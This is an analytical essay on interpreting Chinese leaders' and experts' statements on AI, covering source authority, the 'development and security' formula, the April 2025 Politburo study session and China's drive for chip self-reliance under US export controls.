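# What Chinese Leaders and Experts Say About AI Competition and Self-Reliance

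## Who speaks for China on AI, and how much weight each voice carries

China is the main competitor of the United States in advanced artificial intelligence, and its leaders have treated the technology as a national priority since 2017. The Chinese Communist Party, led by General Secretary Xi Jinping, runs the country and stands above the state. Under Xi are the Politburo, about two dozen senior leaders who generally meet once a month, and the Central Committee, which has about two hundred members and whose full sessions are called plenums. The State Council, led by Premier Li Qiang, is the central government and directs the ministries. All of them publish on AI, as do party newspapers, professors and the founders of AI companies. Much of what outsiders know about why China wants AI comes from these public statements, which range from instructions that bind millions of officials to views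 that commit nobody.

China's present AI policy goes back to July 2017, when the State Council told every province and ministry to help build a "first-mover advantage" in AI in *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). It wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025. By 2030, according to the summary in China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Chinese theory, technology and applications should lead the world. ChinAI Archive's *The Plan* lists output targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 400 billion in 2025. The 2030 goal caught attention abroad, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017. Policy has since moved in cycles. In *China's AI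 Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe a government torn between control and growth, which favors one or the other depending on how strong it thinks China's technology and economy are.

### Ranking the sources

The most authoritative texts are those that the leadership approves collectively. According to *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, Howard Wang's 2025 study for the US research organisation RAND, these include the reports to the five-yearly Party Congress, the five-year plans and the communiqués of Central Committee plenums. Drafters of a Congress report work for about a year and receive several thousand proposed changes, so every sentence in the final text has survived review by many people.

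Xi's speeches and the summaries of Politburo meetings come just behind. Party rules now require officials to check new party documents against Xi's speeches. The press reflects the same order. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, counted close to 600 *People's Daily* headlines in 2025 that mentioned Xi, more than three times as many as mentioned Premier Li.

State Council plans and ministry rules rank a step lower as statements of doctrine, but they are often more useful to an official with a budget to spend. It also matters which office wrote them. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) named the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, as the clear leader in AI rules up to that point, and noted that its main expertise is in controlling online content. Its AI rules will therefore tend to treat AI as a source of content.

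The party also speaks through its newspapers. An editorial in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's paper, ranks highest, followed by an article by an unnamed "commentator"; the Central Committee approves the views in both. Other articles appear under the names of invented columnists, which mislead outsiders. "Ren Zhongping" writes weighty pieces for general readers, and "Zhong Sheng" comments, often in alarm, on foreign affairs. *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda* (Tsai and Kao, 2013) lists the names of more than 20 writing teams behind such bylines and describes the names as a code from which party insiders can tell which office is speaking. *Pseudonyms with Chinese Characteristics* (Gitter and Fang) is a guide to these pseudonyms for foreign readers.

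A text carries less authority when a real person signs it. In 2015 Qu Qingshan, then head of the party's history research office, explained the background of Xi's "Chinese Dream" slogan in the *Beijing Daily*. Howard Wang classes the article as semi-authoritative because it gives the view of an influential man, probably one of several views circulating among officials. A minister's signed essay belongs near the top of this class, because the writer runs a ministry but has not spoken for the Politburo. Most signed articles in *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, are also semi-authoritative. *Qiushi* also prints speeches by Xi, which keep his authority wherever they appear. Its website carries lighter commentary, which deserves much less weight than the printed journal.

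Foreign reporters often ignore such differences. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) discusses the complaint that they quote the *Global Times*, a state-run tabloid, as if it spoke for China. The article suggests using a classification by Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, who sorts Chinese sources into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* cautions that Miller's lists are incomplete and concern foreign policy towards the United States. Since AI is also a matter of domestic policy, her classification is only a guide here.

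Scholars cannot give orders, but they supply ideas to people who can. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, observes that academics fill the government's advisory bodies and that officials consult them on policy, while Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able than American executives to shape public debate. Experts' wording sometimes reaches top leaders. In September 2021, an expert committee under the science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control". In October 2023, Xi put nearly the same words into the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles for international rules. State-linked think tanks, such as the telecommunications academy CAICT, also supply ideas to policymakers.

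Scholars' public statements still need some interpreting. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading researchers, notes that savvy experts do not contradict party guidelines and that a prominent one may repeat a message on instruction. Experts have considerable room where the leadership has not settled its position, and what they choose to say there is some evidence of what they believe. The essay acknowledges that some may talk about AI risk to win a place among the world's far-sighted technologists. They can also have a commercial interest. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who has warned about unsafe AI for years, is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security. But the essay argues that the warnings are probably not a show for foreigners, since most come from Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody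 promoted abroad. That seems right, and the language and audience of a statement also help in judging what ministers and founders say.

Company founders carry the least weight on what the state intends. They are the best sources on what their own firms can build and what holds them back. But a company must file any model with the Cyberspace Administration before launching it in China, as Alex Colville explains in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Founders who depend on that approval have reason to be careful about what they say.

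This ranking reflects whom each text binds, not how candid it is. Howard Wang describes an internal channel (*neibu*), where officials argue over proposals, and a public one (*gongkai*), where they publish what the leadership has already agreed. The more authoritative a public text is, the more it has been polished. Lower officials show loyalty by repeating the leaders' new phrases word for word, a practice called *biaotai*. Xi has complained that memorising phrases is not enough, but a local official told the researcher Xueguang Zhou that an account of one's work that omits the projects dictated from above "is not a good report". So when a minister repeats Xi on AI, readers learn little about what the minister thinks, and whatever the minister adds is more informative.

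### How a readout is made

Outsiders usually know what Xi said at a meeting only from a readout, the official summary that state media publish in place of a transcript. For AI, the most closely watched readouts come from Politburo study sessions. Roughly every six weeks, according to a translators' note to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the Politburo brings in one or more experts to lecture on a single subject, and Xi gives a speech. In that readout, from the April 2025 session on AI, almost every paragraph has "Xi Jinping stressed" or "pointed out" near its start. The readout mentions that the expert gave advice but doesn't report what it was.

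Zichen Wang (2026) explains in *Reading the July Politburo Meeting* that when the phrase "the meeting emphasized" appears in a readout, the judgment that follows comes mainly from the highest-ranking person present. The Politburo then issues it as the view of all. Outsiders cannot tell who disagreed or how much the editors cut. The best method is to compare the new text with the last comparable one and look for changes in verbs and modifiers. Even this is uncertain, because a phrase may be dropped for editorial reasons. Zichen Wang calls the resulting conclusions probabilistic, so a single changed word is not enough to support a theory of Chinese AI policy.

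The adjectives matter because the party governs partly through set phrases, called *tifa* in Chinese. Leaders settle the wording in private, sometimes after long debate. In the 1980s, a reform group under the Central Committee argued for two days over one phrase. Once leaders publish a phrase, officials must repeat it exactly, because under party doctrine a change in wording means a change in policy.

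The formula "development and security" (发展和安全), now standard in statements on AI, took years to win the party's backing. In 2002 General Secretary Jiang Zemin declared that development must be the party's top priority. In 2014 Xi began arguing for equal emphasis on security, but a 2015 plenum communiqué and the five-year plan that followed both put development first again, and few officials repeated his new phrases. A plenum did not adopt an "integrated approach to development and security" until 2020. Howard Wang counted 40 references to the phrase in Chinese newspapers in 2019, 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021.

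So even Xi needed six years to turn a personal view into the party's line, which is why plenum documents rank above a leader's speech. But the method has weaknesses. An analyst in 2014 could not have known that Xi was meeting resistance, because the silence became noticeable only when it ended. Counting terms also works only across many publications. Analysts made much of "security" appearing 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in 2017. Howard Wang rejects drawing conclusions from those counts, because a party newspaper warned readers in 2012 not to judge importance by how often a word appears in a document.

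### Words that translators dispute

*Anquan* (安全) causes the most trouble because it means both "safety" and "security". Chinese officials use it for the cybersecurity of a model, for keeping politically sensitive text off the internet, and for preventing an AI catastrophe. One national standard has the word twice in its title. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), renders the first as the "security" in "Cybersecurity" and the second as "Safety". The word can also cover the supply of parts. MLex's *China calls for independence in AI chips, frameworks amid US curbs* (2025) reported that in September 2025 a senior official of the Cyberspace Administration urged China to rely less on imported chips while outlining measures for AI security governance.

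Specialists disagree about what the party mainly means by AI "safety". Sheehan told the China Media Project that the term used to refer mostly to ideological and content security, but had begun to shift towards the Western sense, with its concern about catastrophic risks. His main evidence is the plenum decision of July 2024, in which the party promised "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". That clause appears in a subsection on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosafety, while the document discusses AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concludes that the drafters had large-scale dangers to the public in mind, though which ones remained unclear.

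Colville draws the opposite conclusion from rules the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025. The rules list 31 risks, with breaches of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions and update the question set monthly. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two answered with praise for government policy and named no programme.

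Both men seem to read their documents correctly. A plenum decision on disaster prevention and a standard for public chatbots use the same word, but they come from different offices with different concerns. Colville also argues that the Chinese companies that signed an "AI safety" pledge in December 2024 probably meant "safety" in the political sense, since 10 of the 17 signatories had helped write the standard. That inference is weaker, because a company can filter political content for the regulator and also worry about dangerous models. In *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, an interview from 2026, Sheehan says readers have to settle the ambiguity text by text. In his own translations, he writes "safety/security" where the context leaves both meanings open.

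"Independent and controllable" (*zizhu kekong*, 自主可控) refers to the supply of chips and software free of what DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project, calls "problematic foreign dependencies or interference". The English misleads in another way, because readers may take "controllable" to mean that the AI obeys people. CSET prefers "autonomously controllable", which is even easier to misread like this. Chinese leaders also ask for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). In that phrase "controllable" does describe AI itself, although Sheehan thinks that for years the leaders who used it were thinking more about national control over the technology than about its technical safety.

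Translators also disagree about *zizhu* on its own. In the phrase *zizhu chuangxin*, *chuangxin* means "innovation", and *zizhu* can be translated as "independent" or "indigenous". DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) explains that the two translations suggest different motives. "Independent" suggests a country that wants to escape foreign pressure and is willing to loosen its ties with the world economy. "Indigenous" suggests that it wants more valuable industries at home, as most governments do. Chinese military media tend towards the first sense, while the economic zones that offer tax breaks for research use the term more neutrally.

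### Three motives, and the example of self-reliance

A government can pursue AI for security, material or status motives. The security motive is to avoid threats, including foreign attack, loss of chip supplies, unrest at home and AI that escapes human control. The material motive is to gain wealth and growth, and the status motive is to gain rank and recognition. If one motive dominated, it should show in what leaders talk about and, more reliably, in what they fund.

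| Dominant motive | What one would expect leaders to say | What one would expect them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Name dangers and the rivals behind them; dwell on parts that others can withhold | Buy domestic chips even when they are worse and dearer, and go on doing so if the rival offers to sell |
| Material | Talk about productivity, new industries and jobs | Buy the best chips at the best price from anyone; put money into uses of AI that pay |
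| Status | Talk about world firsts, rankings and national revival | Fund showpieces, host summits, and insist on a leading part in writing the rules |

Leaders' words alone rarely settle what motivates them. "Self-reliance and self-strengthening" (自立自强) is the goal of producing key technologies at home so that no foreign state can cut them off. Xi argued for it at length in May 2018, as the Trump administration was becoming more willing to interfere with Chinese access to key components, and *Qiushi* published the speech in March 2021. Analysts can find support for whichever motive they favour in that speech, *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (Xi 2021). Xi makes a security argument that core technologies sometimes "cannot be purchased when needed", so China can guarantee its economy and defence only by holding them itself. He also makes a material argument that innovation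 will move Chinese industry towards the high end of global value chains. And he says much about national standing, including that self-reliance lets China hold its own among the nations of the world and that a science superpower needs "iconic" achievements.

Xi's shorter statements put the motives for self-reliance closer together. China Daily's *Xi inspects Wuhan, stresses China's self-reliance in science and technology* (2022) reports that in Wuhan in June 2022 he called self-reliance the foundation of national prosperity and the key to national security in a single sentence. The official English text of a May 2021 speech, carried by China Daily (2023), calls it "a strategic support" for national development. China Media Project's *China Turns Up the Volume on Self-Reliance* (2021) discusses the same speech alongside Xi's ambition to make China a "science and technology power". In February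 2026, El Ciudadano's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Self-Reliance in Science and Technology* described it as the "key" to a great modern socialist nation, which could mean prosperity, security or power.

Howard Wang points out that many set phrases are designed to join two conflicting aims, so that officials who care about either can repeat them. Security and growth also support each other. Growth pays for weapons and keeps the public content, and Jiang treated it as a matter of the regime's survival. Sheehan quotes a saying popular with Chinese policy advisers: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Anyone who believes this need not choose between the security motive and the economic one. Experts differ over which motive they emphasize. After the April 2025 study session, Kristy Loke told DigiChina that Beijing saw a contest it could win by using AI in the economy, while Paul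 Triolo saw the same readout as a response to an existential threat.

Mao Zedong pursued self-reliance when China had hostile powers on almost every side, and he moved key industries inland in case of an American or Soviet attack. Deng Xiaoping gave priority instead to growth and learning from richer countries. Hu Jintao, the leader from 2002 to 2012, promoted home-grown innovation mainly to move Chinese firms up the value chain. Xi stressed the risk of depending on foreigners, most strongly after American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The timing suggests that fear of being cut off made an old economic policy urgent, though it does not show that the other motives went away. ORCA's *Institutionalisation of Self-Reliance in China’s Tech Strategy* treats self-reliance as a doctrine that ties technology to national security and the party's legitimacy, while also driving the upgrading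 of domestic industry.

The status motive is the hardest to isolate, since any success can be a source of pride. openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* argues for it by pointing to the "Century of Humiliation", the Chinese name for the period of foreign domination that began with the Opium Wars. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described chip exports as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which the article likens to those wars. China's response to such an offer is about as good a test of its motives as is available. A government that wanted growth above all would take the chips and ignore the remark. One that feared a cut-off would limit its purchases however politely the seller spoke, and one that cared most about status might refuse because of the insult and later accept the same chips on better terms. Each choice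 means giving something up, so it is better evidence of motive than another speech on self-reliance.

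## The Politburo study session of April 2025: development paired with security

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018 and its second on 25 April 2025. In the years between, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, chatbots came into everyday use, and the Chinese start-up DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with the models it released in December 2024 and January 2025. The official subject of the second session was "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI.

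### What Xi told the Politburo

Xi first praised the party's work, which he said had produced a "comprehensive and systematic leap" in China's AI strength. He then acknowledged "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and key core technologies. This acknowledgment appears in the Chinese text, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, prints beside an English translation in *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*. CSET's translation of the Xinhua report omits it, probably by accident, and goes straight from the leap to "We must face disparities head-on". Its readers see Xi demand more effort but don't learn where he thought China was behind.

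Xi said China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to gain an advantage in AI. He told officials to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, and to build an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. He also told them to use the "new whole-nation system", the policy of steering state, market and research resources towards chosen technologies. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, called the passage more bad news for Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and more good news for its Chinese rival Huawei.

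Xi then listed four strengths China has in applying AI: plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many settings in which to use the technology, and a huge market. He said AI should upgrade traditional industries and open up new ones, with companies leading the work and universities and research institutes joining in. He also said officials should help with tax policy, government purchasing, intellectual property rules and access to facilities, and schools at every level should teach AI.

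Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* overstates the change when it describes this as the first time that top leaders had explicitly endorsed company-led innovation, after decades of relying on universities and state institutes. In April 2016 Xi urged internet companies to become the main force in research and innovation, according to Sichuan University's *党的十八大以来习近平总书记关于网信工作的重要论述选编* (2019), a Chinese-language collection of his statements. He had asked for much the same in 2014. At most, companies moved from being the "main body" of innovation to leading it.

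One of the six paragraphs that report Xi's speech is about risk. He said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities for development and "unprecedented risks and challenges", but he did not name any specific risks. He said officials should write laws, regulations and ethical rules faster, and build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable".

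In the last paragraph, Xi said AI "can be an international public good" and that China should help the countries of the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, build up their technology. He also wanted governments to agree soon on common rules and standards. Bishop thought this read like a smart response to a draft American rule that sorted countries into three tiers and limited how much AI computing power each could get. The rule may explain why Xi gave the subject a separate paragraph, but he had made a similar offer in December 2015. At the World Internet Conference in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, he promised money and technical support so that developing countries could share in the benefits of the internet.

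### What changed after 2018

The account of the first session in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) makes a line-by-line comparison possible.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Official subject | The current state and trends of AI | Strengthening the development and supervision of AI |
| Technical terms | Deep learning, human-machine cooperation, group intelligence, autonomous operation | High-end chips and basic software; no type of AI |
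| Rivalry | Gaining the initiative in "global science and technology competition" | Gaining an advantage and holding the initiative; no mention of competition |
| Core technology | To be "firmly grasped in our own hands" | To be "independent and controllable" |
| Uses of AI | Industry, health care, schools, elder care, government services, public security | Industry and scientific research |
| Risk | Two sentences at the end of a paragraph on public services | A paragraph of its own, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
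| Other countries | No passage | The closing paragraph |

Much of Xi's message was the same in 2018 and 2025. In both years he called AI a strategic technology leading a new industrial revolution, counted the country's data and market among its advantages, and asked for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". He already worried about dependence in 2018, when he told officials to pay attention to China's shortcomings in core technology, but by 2025 he was naming the products he wanted.

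The omissions are harder to interpret. The 2025 session had no equivalent of Xi's 2018 instruction to use AI widely in public security. He is very unlikely to have lost interest in the subject, since the Politburo had devoted a whole study session to public order and preventing social risks two months earlier.

Helen Toner of CSET noted in the DigiChina forum that the 2025 readout mentions neither generative AI nor large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It also does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them at nearly all such tasks. Readouts are short and written for a wide audience, but they can still include technical terms. The 2018 readout named deep learning, then the leading method in the field, along with several other technical trends. Toner allowed that officials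 may have thought the new systems unimportant or may have preferred not to discuss them in public.

### Where the pairing came from

Xi's remarks pair development with security, although the readout does not contain the set phrase "development and security". He links development to supervision in the subject of the session, to "governance" in his opening remarks, and to risk in the paragraph on safety.

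He had applied the pattern to technology since his second year in power. On 27 February 2014 he chaired the first meeting of a new leading group on cybersecurity and "informatization", the official term for spreading information technology through the economy and government. In the Chinese text he calls the two "two wings of one body, two wheels of one drive" and says officials must plan them together. Without cybersecurity there is no national security, he said, and without informatization there is no modernization. In the official English version, *Build China into a Cyberpower* (Xi 2021), he asks for security and development to "proceed in tandem". He also said that China needed powerful technology of its own. China Media Project's *Strong Cyber Power* describes the meeting's programme as a route to self-reliance and, through it, to national security.

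Seven weeks later Xi extended the idea from the internet to government as a whole. In *A Holistic View of National Security* (Xi 2021), a speech to the new National Security Commission, he told the party to make national security its "top priority". Jiang Zemin had already given development that status in 2002, so the party now had two top priorities, and its leaders needed to explain how they fitted together.

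Xi asked for both development and security, but his explanations of how they relate varied. At Wuzhen in December 2015, with foreign heads of government in the audience, he said that security guarantees development and that development is the purpose of security. In April 2016 he told a meeting of Chinese officials, experts and internet companies that security is the precondition of development and that development guarantees security. Both statements are in Sichuan University's collection. The audiences may account for the difference, because Xi also used the Wuzhen speech to invite foreign investment.

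The October 2020 plenum adopted the pairing in its proposal for the 2021 to 2025 five-year plan. Xi explained the decision to the Politburo that December. According to *Pursue a Holistic Approach to National Security* (Xi 2023), this was the first time the guiding principles for a five-year plan period had included coordinating development and security, and officials were to treat the two as "of equal importance".

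Later documents repeated and strengthened the wording. *Strengthening Security Through Development and Seeking Development Amidst Security*, a Chinese article by Li and Wu from January 2026, records that the party wrote the wording into its constitution in 2022 and into the proposal for the next five-year plan in October 2025. At the session on public order in February 2025, Xi told officials that development is a hard truth and so is security, Xinhua reported. The first half is a slogan of Deng Xiaoping's that officials had quoted for decades to justify putting growth first.

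### What the pairing does

Like the other set phrases that Howard Wang describes, the formula joins two aims that can conflict, and officials need not rank them. A party article published after the 2020 plenum, which appears in English as Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrate Development and Security, Consolidate a Protective Barrier Around the State*, calls development the party's top priority and security the "fundamental prerequisite" for it. Neither, it adds, may come at the expense of the other. It does not say what to do when they conflict, for example when a safety test would delay a product that a province wants to sell. The proposal that the CCP Central Committee (2020) approved provides no measure either and leaves numerical targets to later plans.

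The formula of pairing development with security has allowed very different AI policies since 2020. Singer and Sheehan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describe a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, followed by a "Catch-Up Era" in which the government loosened its restrictions to revive growth. The formula was in force during both periods, so no one could have predicted the change from its wording alone.

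Still, the pairing favours security in one respect, because the party had long described economic development as its central task. Raising security to the same level meant that development no longer ranked above it. The Center for Strategic Translation says that taking the idea seriously would require a dramatic departure from earlier priorities. The political scientist Minxin Pei (2025), in *Same Strategy, But Different Emphasis*, thinks this departure has happened, and calls the course set in October 2020 a "security-centered development strategy".

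Xi also ranks "political security", meaning the security of state power and the political system, above all other kinds. He said so in the December 2020 speech, immediately after the point about equal importance, and again in February 2025. If an AI product threatened party rule, an official would have little doubt that security came first, however useful the product was. The guidance on other dangers is looser. In April 2016 Xi said that absolute security does not exist and warned against pursuing it regardless of cost.

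The pairing also makes dependence on foreign technology a security problem. Xi explained why in *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* (Xi 2016), where he called foreign control of core technology China's "greatest hidden danger". He compared an internet company that relies on foreign components to a house built on someone else's foundation, which may collapse at the first blow however large and beautiful it is. On this view, a foreign chip is a risk even when it is cheap and works well, because the supplier's government can stop the next delivery. By the same reasoning, funding a Chinese chipmaker serves both development and security.

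Xi gave that speech more than six years before the American chip controls of October 2022, so the controls cannot have created the worry, though they gave him good reason to keep it. In the same speech he rejected the view that China should shut itself off and start afresh. He wanted officials to work out which technologies China could import if they were secure and controllable, which it could import and improve, which it could develop with foreigners, and which it had to develop alone. By April 2025 he had put high-end chips and basic software among the technologies that China must master. Li and Wu still listed high-end chips and industrial software among China's dependencies in January 2026. In the same paragraph they named unfinished rules for AI as another weakness, so this formula treats gaps in regulation, as well as in technology, as security problems.

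### How the specialists read the session

DigiChina published its forum within about a week of the session, and the contributors disagreed about what Xi was mainly trying to say.

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute summed up the message as "game on for AI supremacy". In his view, Chinese leaders feared that the United States meant to reach AGI first and use it against them, and the passage on chips was their direct response. The passage supports him on self-reliance, but less so on supremacy. The Chinese word is *youshi* (优势), which CSET translates as "superiority" and CSIS as "advantage", and Xi did not mention the United States, AGI or competition. His 2018 remarks were more openly competitive. Triolo relies instead on the timing of the session, which followed two years of tightening American controls. The timing is reasonable evidence of the pressures on Xi, but it does not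 show that he wanted supremacy rather than protection from being cut off. Kevin Neville, another contributor, argued that governments everywhere were trying to reduce their exposure to similar shocks.

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, interpreted Beijing's plan to win by using AI in the economy as an alternative to pursuing AGI. She based this on the readout's emphasis on applications, which appears in its headline, and on an earlier slogan of Xi's that directs science towards economic value. But when Xi said what China needed in order to gain an advantage, he named breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools. Adoption came in the next paragraph, as a way to use China's existing strengths. The readout is therefore more consistent with a plan to pursue both breakthroughs and adoption than with a decision to forgo frontier research, but it is not enough to establish whether Beijing is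 racing to AGI.

Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute went further and saw tacit support for AGI, as long as it was useful and reasonably safe. She started from Xi's call for a "paradigm shift", a phrase that AI developers also use for leaps in what their systems can do. In the readout, however, the phrase refers to AI changing how scientific research is done. Her other examples, from the *People's Daily* and elsewhere, show that the phrase was spreading among Chinese officials and writers, but they are little evidence of what Xi meant by it.

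Toner was most struck by how little Xi's message had changed since 2018, given how much the technology had. His general description of AI and the goal of controllable systems did stay much the same, but on chips, supervision and foreign policy he was more specific or raised something new. Toner also took the choice of lecturer as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newest systems, since Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University works on computer vision and pattern recognition. This is weak evidence, because someone as senior as Zheng would be a natural choice for a general lecture whatever the Politburo thought of chatbots. Geopolitechs notes that he co-founded China's first dedicated AI research institute in 1986.

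Analysts disagree less about risk. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called Xi's phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" his most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, agreed that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks unprecedented, but thought Xi was emphasising existing policy without changing its direction. Ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025 already referred to similar mechanisms for monitoring and response. The agencies that write technical standards also had detailed work plans, so it was unclear whether his words would speed up their work.

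Wagner and Zhou's reading fits the text better, and older readouts strengthen it. Wagner and Zhou considered a paragraph on safety unusual for such a high-level document. But the readouts of the study sessions on big data in December 2017 and on blockchain in October 2019, both in the Sichuan University collection, each have a paragraph on security. At the 2017 session, Xi asked for better early warning of threats to data. By comparison, the 2018 session on AI was unusual in giving risk so little space. The 2025 session brought AI into line with other technologies and added stronger language.

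Singer drew two further conclusions that need more support. He thought Xi's remarks lent credibility to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association's creation as a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China. The readout of Xi's remarks does not mention the association. Singer also traced the phrase "public good" to international statements on AI safety, including one scientists issued in Venice in 2024. Xi may have borrowed the phrase, but he used it to describe AI itself, in a paragraph about sharing technology and setting standards.

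None of the contributors could say which dangers Xi had in mind. Wagner and Zhou observed that existing Chinese rules dealt mostly with political content, privacy and bias, while standards bodies and security experts had begun to refer to more extreme risks, including threats to human existence. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo had discussed those too. Xi's instructions are consistent with either kind of risk, because a system for early warning and emergency response would be useful against an AI that escaped human control as well as against a flood of faked videos or an attack on a power grid.

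## Chip controls and the case for self-reliance

The US had restricted technology sales to China before the chip controls of October 2022. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from selling processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer then ranked as the fastest in the world. In March 2016 the US Commerce Department accused ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, of selling American technology to Iran and put the company on the Entity List, which meant that American companies needed a licence to supply it. The department suspended the ban within weeks, but the case was still recent when Xi gave his speech on foreign control of core technology on 19 April.

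### What Xi asked for in 2016

Xi said that four of the world's ten strongest internet companies were Chinese, yet China still lagged badly in core technology. He used "core technology" to mean the basic technology that many products share, "trump card" technology that would give China its own advantage, and advanced technology that could overturn existing industries.

China could not buy these things, he said, or obtain them in exchange for access to its market. Its research spending had yet to produce clear results. He thought the country had spread its money too thinly, let research end in reports instead of products, and allowed companies and departments to put their own interests first. He saw the American pairing of Microsoft's Windows and Intel's chips as a model, and he liked a suggestion that Chinese companies form an alliance for high-end chips.

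Xi also said in the speech that new Chinese products would naturally have some faults, which their makers could fix only if people used the products. On that reasoning, the government should find buyers for domestic technology before it is as good as foreign technology, which helps to explain what China did with Nvidia's chips ten years later. The Diplomat's *Xi Jinping Tech Speech Signals Tougher Times for Foreign Firms* (2016) took the speech as a hint that Beijing still meant to push foreign companies out of the Chinese market. Xi had said that foreign internet companies were welcome if they obeyed Chinese law, but this did not commit China to keep buying from them.

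The speech was also about national standing. Xi began with the industrial revolution, which China missed, and the Opium War, after which he said the nation sank into poverty and let itself be "trampled on". He said China must never lose such an opportunity again. In this account, a country that falls behind loses its rank and its safety together, so readers cannot tell from the speech which mattered more to him.

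### Ten years of restrictions

| Date | What Washington did | What China said or did soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Put ZTE on the Entity List, then suspended the ban | Xi warned about foreign control of core technology |
| April 2018 | Barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years; lifted the ban in July | Xi repeated his call for breakthroughs in core technology |
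| May 2019 | Put Huawei on the Entity List | The commerce ministry announced a list of "unreliable" foreign entities |
| October 2022 | Limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | A Party Congress promised to win the battle for core technologies; China complained to the World Trade Organization |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to weaker AI chips | China began to require permits for graphite exports |
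| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and more tools and software | China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April to July 2025 | Blocked, then allowed, sales of Nvidia's H20 | The internet regulator summoned Nvidia |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allowed sales of the stronger H200 to approved customers | China limited imports of the H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote use of advanced chips in other countries | The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures |

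The second ZTE ban did far more damage than the first. ZTE could not make its products without American parts, and within weeks it stopped most of its business. Four days after the order, Xi addressed another national conference on cybersecurity and informatization. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping's April 20 Speech* (2018) notes that the conference followed an upgrade of the party's internet authorities, so ZTE was probably not the reason for holding it. In the official summary, Xi asks for determination, perseverance and focus in core technology, as he had in 2016, and the ban gave him new evidence for that argument. He had also used the phrase "core technology" often in the 2016 speech, according to a timeline in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center*.

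The timing also suggests that the goal of self-reliance is older than the chip controls. The US Commerce Department published the controls on 7 October 2022, and the Party Congress opened on 16 October. The year-long drafting of the Congress report was almost over when the controls came out, so they cannot have had much influence on its promise to win the battle for core technologies.

The controls probably changed companies' behaviour more than leaders' aims. Xi had for years wanted Chinese firms to use Chinese technology, but firms that could buy better American chips had little reason to do so. After October 2022, they had to consider that they might lose access to those chips.

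Cai Cuihong, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, says the last three American administrations all regarded China as America's most important strategic competitor in AI. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview from August, she says that the first Trump administration mainly decided which Chinese companies could have American technology. In her account, the Biden administration restricted each ingredient that limits how far a country's AI can advance, from chip design and manufacturing to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. She says the second Trump administration also wants other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards.

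If Cai is right, Chinese officials gain nothing by waiting for a friendlier president. Frequent changes in American policy also give them a simpler reason for distrust. The Biden administration issued its three-tier rule on AI computing power in January 2025, and the Trump administration repealed it in May, as Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) recounts. The Trump administration also blocked H20 sales in April and allowed them again in July. A company planning a data centre to run for years cannot rely on chips supplied under such changeable rules, whatever Washington intends.

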